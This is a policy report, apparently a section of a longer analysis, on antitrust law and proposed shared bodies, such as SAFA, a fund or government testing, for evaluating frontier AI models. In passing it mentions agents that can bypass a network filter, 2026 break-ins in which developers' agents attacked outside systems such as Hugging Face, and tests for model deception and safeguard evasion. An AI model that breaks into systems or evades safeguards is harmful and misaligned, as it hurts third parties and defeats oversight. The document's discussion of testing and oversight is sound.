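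Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter. The Department may reply that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, that it might do so, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing, and the Department can still decide to challenge the plan later. A letter would still be useful for a shared evaluator, because the developers could describe its rules on data and staff in detail. In 2000 the Department gave a favourable reply to an electricity research institute that wanted its members to exchange information about computer vulnerabilities.

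The Justice Department and the FTC made the same point more generally in an April 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity. They said companies were unlikely to have antitrust problems if they shared technical information about attacks, such as the traces that malicious software leaves. According to Mondaq, the statement is a useful model for exchanging information about threats and vulnerabilities but does not settle whether developers may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates. Most notices sent through the Frontier Model Forum seem to resemble the information the statement covers.

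Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts certain exchanges of information about cyber threats and defences from antitrust law. The exemption concerns threats to computer systems, so it might cover a warning that agents can bypass a network filter, but probably not a warning that a model can help make a biological weapon. Congress originally set the act to expire in September 2025 and then extended it briefly, so a developer would need to check that it was still in force.

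The government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers used this route during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials would have to supervise the agreement, and it would have to serve national defence, which the act defines broadly.

### The missing guidelines

In 2000, the two agencies also issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* reports that the agencies thought the guidelines did not reflect later court rulings and modern business methods. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

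In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on new guidance, including guidance on data sharing. They had issued no replacement guidance by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update that month as still in progress. The agencies appear not to have issued any by late November.

The loss of the old guidelines matters less to frontier developers than it may seem. The guidelines created "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market, and for research projects with at least three comparable, independent competitors. If five of six leading developers joined one research project, it would have at most one comparable competitor and would fall outside the research safety zone. New guidelines would help the largest companies more if they described kinds of cooperation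 that are acceptable regardless of market share.

### The dispute over an exemption

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He also suggested that developers in democratic countries might coordinate limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The broad exemption is much harder to grant than the narrow waiver, because it would protect a kind of agreement that courts usually condemn.

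Ferguson responded on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspected the companies wanted rules that would keep new competitors out and an exemption that would let existing ones cooperate. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies had similar concerns. The objection applies mainly to a broad exemption. A waiver that covered only warnings about attacks and let small developers receive them would be unlikely to protect anyone from competition.

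Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion, saying two days later that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had asked for one yet and that the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats.

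Two prominent enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He and Amodei partly disagree about what the companies want to do. Kanter's argument applies to test suites and threat notices, but it doesn't help developers that want to slow down together, and he presumably wouldn't want it to.

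Other antitrust specialists mostly favour clearer guidance over an exemption, as did most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Some contributors recommended business-review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that officials should not trade off competition against safety.

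These positions carry very different legal weight:

| Type of statement | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The Sherman Act and the research act | Binds courts, agencies and companies |
| Appeals court ruling | The two casino cases | Binds lower federal courts in the same region |
| Official guidance | The 2014 cybersecurity statement | Explains how the agencies intend to enforce the law, but courts need not follow it |
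| Business-review letter | The 2000 reply to the electricity institute | States the Justice Department's current intentions about one plan |
| Serving officials' remarks | Ferguson on moats, Woodward on meetings | No legal force, but a clue to what the agencies will do |
| Former officials' opinions | Khan and Kanter | No legal force |

Remarks by serving officials can also go out of date quickly. The antitrust division had three heads in the first nine months of 2026. In April, a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head, about the developers' cooperation against companies that copy their models. He declined to discuss it in detail but said his staff monitored such activity, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A developer that relied on Woodward's friendlier tone would have no protection if his successor disagreed.

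### The subscribers' lawsuit

Customers can sue regardless of what officials say. On 18 September, four subscribers filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Elon Musk's AI company). They claim the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the heads of the other companies publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to any company slowing down by itself.

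The case has two weaknesses. Praising a proposal is not agreeing to carry it out, especially when the proposal asks for government help first. The subscribers must also show that the slowdown harmed them. In a 2026 case against Google, a judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would have existed without Google's contracts. The subscribers would have similar trouble proving what AI developers would have sold them without the slowdown.

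The lawsuit still burdens the companies, even if they win. In November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Developers that want to pool a service should therefore use separate meetings and contracts to keep it apart from any discussion of the pace of development. Otherwise, a plaintiff could present an ordinary shared evaluator as a means of carrying out an illegal slowdown.

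### Does fear of the law prevent useful cooperation?

Felstead mainly argues that legal uncertainty can stop companies from cooperating even when they would win in court. An investigation costs money, takes up executives' time and damages a company's reputation. A developer under commercial pressure may decide that a joint safety project isn't worth the risk. He cites Anthropic, which told the US government in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers could work together on safety standards.

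The fear is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Anthropic had an interest in asking for more freedom, and projects that lawyers prevented leave few public traces. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have tested only released models in 2025 because they feared regulators, but protecting trade secrets would explain the choice equally well. Developers have also cooperated without an exemption. They set up the Forum's exchange, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

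Competition law seems to slow cooperation and make it more expensive. Antitrust was one of the issues in the year of preparation before the Forum's exchange began. Clear guidance could reduce the delay and expense for every later project, whereas each business-review letter covers only one.

Felstead proposes that Congress extend the research act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided they are temporary, transparent and open to review. Felstead also proposes an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity act. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would protect exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk", while letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft would help developers exchange warnings, but its wording is broad enough that a company might claim protection for telling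 rivals its release dates. Congress could prevent this by excluding prices, release dates and individual companies' compute plans from the exemption.

### Article 101 in Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers from European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between companies and also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Mayer Brown notes that European enforcers can therefore pursue companies over an exchange of information alone. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

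The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some information exchanges as harmful by their nature, including those about current and future production capacity or future product features that matter to consumers. A private ledger of current training compute could fall into this category, as could an early warning that described a rival's next model in detail. A single disclosure may be enough, even through a third party such as a shared evaluator. The guidelines recommend using older data and combined totals, and giving access only to staff who don't make commercial decisions. They bind the Commission in practice, but not the EU's courts.

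Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. The companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and prove it if challenged. A separate regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. A shared test suite could probably meet the four conditions, but a joint delay by all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last one.

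Technical cooperation between competitors can become illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust. The Commission accepted some of the joint technical work, including common standards for the cleaning fluid. But the companies had also coordinated the size of the fluid tanks and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler took part too but was not fined because it had reported the cartel. AI developers could likewise agree on a minimum safety test, but they would break the law if they also agreed that none of them would do better than the minimum.

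## Plans for a joint standards body and the alternatives

European law would probably let AI developers agree on a minimum safety test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly preparing an organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that could write one.

The companies have confirmed only the outline of the plan. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. The body's name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and its functions, leadership candidates and launch date come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its 24 September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*,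 put the launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. Stan (2026) repeated the story for The Next Web in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but acknowledges that the site had not verified it. By early December, none of the three companies appeared to have announced that SAFA had opened.

### What SAFA would do

A detailed summary of the report appeared on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, where 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions:

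- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

All four would mainly give developers a common rule, and each developer would still hire its own evaluators. SAFA would become a common provider of evaluations only if it tested models itself, and the companies' working group had not decided whether it would. Some members thought the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lacked the resources to examine increasingly complex models, and wanted SAFA to add its own tests. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

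Incident-reporting rules could also standardise part of what developers log. But none of the reported functions covers compute accounting, where a common rule would be easiest to adopt.

The working group had considered several people for senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached both. The group's list also included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg, but the group had not formally contacted everyone on it.

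The two candidates for scientific adviser know the subject well but have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which tests the sponsors' models and might need SAFA's certificate to keep doing so. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The field has so few experts that SAFA may not find one without such ties. It would therefore need rules on which decisions an adviser must stay out of.

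The membership rules were also undecided. According to 李, the group did not expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It might include them later if their models became capable enough. The companies don't appear to have announced a budget or said how they would divide it.

### Hassabis's proposal

The idea behind SAFA gave the US government a much larger part. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, called for a standards body that the industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. It would work roughly like this:

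1. The body chooses benchmarks and sets a threshold on them. A developer whose model passes the threshold becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer voluntarily shares each such model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that affect national security.
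4. The developer and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that appear after release.
5. Once the tests have proved effective, the government makes passing them a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

Because the threshold depends on what a model can do, the body would not need to know how much compute went into the model. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would write them with the developers at first and later build its own secret tests, which would avoid the kind of ownership dispute that damaged FrontierMath.

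Thirty days is just enough for the 20 business days that the evaluators' standard AEF-1 recommends. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers. This part of his plan carries the greatest antitrust risk, which the federal supervision he proposed would reduce.

The plan quickly won support. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar proposal, under which the SEC would supervise the new body.

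The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 says it followed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and both could be true. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. If so, the companies planned SAFA without government oversight because none was available, and they might accept it later.

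Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

Hassabis named the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which runs the exchanges' common log of orders, as his model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, watches markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes. SAFA, as reported, would have few of FINRA's powers.

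| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that serve the public | Voluntary at first, later a condition of selling frontier models in the US | Rules undecided, with no legal duty to join |
| Fees | Members pay according to factors such as revenue, staff and trading | Mostly industry money | Not announced |
| Inspection | Regular examinations, with power to demand records | Tests before release | Certified outside auditors, and perhaps its own tests |
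| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | In time, a ban on selling a model that fails | Not announced |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | Federal oversight | None |

SAFA lacks compulsory membership and government supervision. It has announced no penalties, and its fees and inspections are unsettled. The missing powers depend on one another. FINRA's threat of expulsion works because an expelled broker generally can't keep serving the public. A developer that left SAFA could still sell its models, so SAFA could threaten it only with bad publicity or the loss of a certificate. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, had a similar weakness at Peach Bottom until the government regulator closed the plant.

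American courts may also require government supervision before a private body can impose severe penalties. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that an AI body would need a legal basis from Congress before it could keep a company out of the market.

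The number of members also matters. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend on pleasing any one of them. If SAFA's three sponsors shared its costs equally, losing one would cut its budget by a third.

FINRA has a mixed record despite its powers. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases. FINRA labelled no brokers as "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk brokers, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG's clients may gain from criticism of FINRA, but the number of labels doesn't depend on SLCG's opinion. A developers' body with weaker powers and fewer members would probably find it even harder to punish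 the companies that fund it.

### The White House accord

While SAFA was still a plan, the government obtained a different promise from a larger group of companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. The accord is a voluntary agreement on controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*), but it has no legal force.

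Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous abilities and break-ins to outside systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then does its own assessment. A committee of independent board members receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

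On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads. CNA reports the dates the White House announced:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
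| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold the board committee's first review of compliance |

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. They could spend that time learning how the company works, but they would have little to judge it against. The board committee's first review is due on the same day as the standards, so the committee may be reviewing plans more than results.

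Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard notes that the accord does not appoint one auditor for all of them or set a single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which could lead to a common rule.

With the invented figures from the cost formula, six companies that each paid for a separate $25 million service would spend $150 million a year, compared with $65 million for a shared one. The extra $85 million would buy six auditors instead of one, which helps only if they use different methods. Because few firms can do this work, the companies might also end up sharing an auditor without planning to, as four developers had with Irregular. The White House could reduce that risk by asking the companies to disclose whom they hire.

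The biggest weakness of the accord is that each company chooses and pays its own auditor. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators show how much a developer can limit their work through a contract. An auditor that reports serious faults may worry about losing the client to a competitor that finds fewer.

### A fund that separates the payment from the choice

Developers could instead pay into a fund whose independent managers choose the evaluators. Unusually good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher.

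Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories and published it in 2013. They chose about half the factories at random, and for these they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories in this group also cut their pollution.

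The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't isolate the effect of central payment. Repeating an AI evaluation is also harder than measuring smoke again. But an AI fund could copy all the changes, including having a second evaluator recheck a random sample of the first one's work.

The closest current proposal comes from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They want to separate three jobs that SAFA might combine. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. Developers would pay for common testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations, for example the research institute RAND together with the Center for Democracy &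 Technology, a civil liberties group.

Under this plan, each developer would sign a single agreement committing it to several years of both funding and access, including access to models it uses only internally. This would prevent a company from continuing to pay while quietly shutting the evaluators out. The public would see ratings, the developer would see detailed findings, and only people with security clearance would see details of the most dangerous abilities.

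Nguyen and colleagues warn that any body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Separating standard-setting from testing doesn't solve this, though enclaves might help once they can run larger models. They also doubt that testing is mature enough to certify a model as safe, particularly when developers keep changing it. They would rather certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and label early results as provisional.

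In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a small AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside research, including work on evaluations. A grant that pays researchers' salaries doesn't oblige a developer to give them access to an unreleased model, so it is important to tie funding to access.

### An international consortium

Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed another arrangement in 2023, an international consortium that would include both developers and outside evaluators. They thought the existing system had too little variety among evaluators, divided the work poorly and gave people bad incentives. A consortium could notice, for example, that five teams were testing whether models help with hacking and none were testing whether they help with sabotage.

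This would reduce duplication without giving one organisation control of every test. It could also help the members respond together when a test revealed a danger, though a joint pause would raise the same antitrust problem as any other agreement between rivals. The main difficulty is the number of parties, since each additional developer, evaluator and country makes coordination harder. Governments might also not want foreign evaluators to see their most sensitive findings.

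### Rivals as testers

Musk's proposal for testing by rivals needs no new organisation. Competing laboratories already have the staff and computing power. A rival has a strong reason to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them, or to test slowly if a delay would help its own product.

In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI avoided much of this problem by testing models that had already been released. Under Musk's plan, each tester would learn in advance what a competitor's model could do and roughly when it would come out. That makes his plan the worst of the alternatives for protecting trade secrets, and competition lawyers would probably object to it too. Rivals could still usefully exchange tests, or check each other's released models after an independent evaluator had examined them.

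### Government testing

Government testing avoids the problem of developers paying their own evaluators. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements for such testing, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The institute was later renamed CAISI.

CAISI's leadership has since been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to Kahn, the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. If the government rejects everyone who has worked at a frontier developer, it will have trouble finding people who can test frontier models.

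An executive order in June 2026 gave the government a larger role. According to EY, it set up a period for reviewing models before release and directed the Treasury to establish a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities, checks them and coordinates repairs. The clearinghouse is a form of pooling, because companies would not each have to search for the same flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

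Amodei wanted to go further than Hassabis. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Amodei's idea to the Federal Aviation Administration because a federal agency could block a dangerous model from its first day. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. CAISI's recent history supports Gadinis's worry about political control, but it doesn't show that companies would do better without any regulator.

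### Audits required by law

A law can require developers to be audited without creating an agency to perform the audits. Illinois will do this from 2028, and Australia plans to require independent evaluation. California's law does not require an annual audit.

These laws could make a shared service more attractive. If every government wrote its own audit rules, a developer might have to pay for several similar audits a year. An auditor that met one common standard could examine the developer once and send each government the parts it needed. SAFA's plan to certify auditors might provide that standard, but governments would have good reason to reject a certificate from a body that the audited companies control. They could certify auditors themselves, or accept SAFA's certificates only if they had a say in its rules.

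### How the forms compare

Several of these arrangements exist only as proposals, so some entries in the table are inferences from their design.

| | Who pays | Who appoints the head | Who sees sensitive data | Who may publish | What happens on failure | Small and open-model developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Not announced | The three sponsors, as far as is known | Certified auditors, and SAFA if it tests models | Not announced | No penalty announced | Mostly outside the first round |
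| Independent fund | Developers, with outside money for standards | Managers independent of developers | Evaluators whom the fund chooses | The fund, except for secret details | Publicity, unless a law adds penalties | The fund could pay for their tests |
| International consortium | Would have to be agreed | Members, probably by vote | Evaluators assigned to each model | Would have to be agreed | Members could respond together | Could join as members |
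| Testing by rivals | Each tester | No head needed | Direct competitors | Both sides, by agreement | The developer decides | Need staff who can test others |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government | Government testers | The government, within its agreements | Depends on the law | Could submit models without paying |
| Audits required by law | Each developer | No common head | Its auditor, and regulators if the law says so | Depends on the law | Penalties set by law | Often exempt below a threshold |
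| White House accord | Each signatory | No common head | Its auditor and board committee | No common rule announced | The board committee oversees repairs | Could adopt the same controls without signing |

Of the options compared, the independent fund best protects the evaluators' judgement, and a legal requirement gives their findings the most force. The two would work well together, since a law could require developers to pay into the fund and give its evaluators access. SAFA and the accord are weaker on both counts, but the accord includes dates, and Meta has signed it.

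Open models need special treatment whichever form developers choose. Nobody can reliably withdraw a model's weights after release, so tests have to come before release to prevent harm. Later evaluation is easier to arrange because anyone can test the model without signing a contract. A shared body could therefore lend small developers its secure test environment before release and leave most of the later testing to outside researchers.

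### Meta's objection and the charge of a cartel

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he supported the accord's several layers of auditing and controls. These positions are consistent because the accord lets Meta choose its own auditor, while SAFA would have Meta's rivals write the rules. Huang also opposes new rules and calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve.

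The break-ins of 2026 weaken the argument that each company can manage alone. Victims such as Hugging Face had no contract with the developers whose agents attacked them and no way to judge those developers' controls beforehand. Leaving each company to manage alone would not have exposed the common fault at Irregular any faster either. Still, Meta has a reasonable complaint if three competitors write standards without it and customers treat them as compulsory.

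Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for rules but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. According to 李, some people in the industry fear the same effect on open models.

Hassabis had already tried to meet this objection. His proposal gives open-source representatives and independent experts seats on the board, exempts start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier, and lets anyone become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says that independent experts would hold a majority. These protections are sensible, but SAFA's sponsors have not publicly committed to any of them. They could answer much of the criticism by publishing the admission rules,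 the fees and the division of board seats before SAFA writes its first standard.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who directs the safety organisation LawZero, accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants independent audits and a precise timetable for making the plan compulsory. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation, which may not solve the problem. On compulsion, Hassabis replies that the tests should be shown to work before a law relies on them. That is a fair reason to begin with a trial, but he sets no deadline for ending it, and SAFA has no announced route to legal force.

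Few of these critics dispute the value of outside testing itself. In a survey published in December 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts which of 27 measures would effectively reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. The experts came from AI safety and from fields such as critical infrastructure, discrimination and weapons. Outside audits before release were among the three measures they rated highest, with more than 60% agreement in each of the four areas of risk. Sharing security information and reporting incidents, which the survey combined into one measure, was also in the top three. The experts were asked whether such measures would work, so their answers aren't evidence for choosing SAFA over a fund or a government agency. The survey also predates the break-ins at Irregular and the British institute, which showed that outside testing can cause harm.

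None of these plans, except perhaps the international consortium, shows how to include China. Hassabis wants the same tests for frontier models from every country, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. A US law could keep an untested model off the American market, but it could not stop people from downloading open weights elsewhere. Kahn adds that a government could build a model for its own military and never seek permission to sell it. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to distrust a body that American companies pay for, and want it to reserve seats for those governments from the start.
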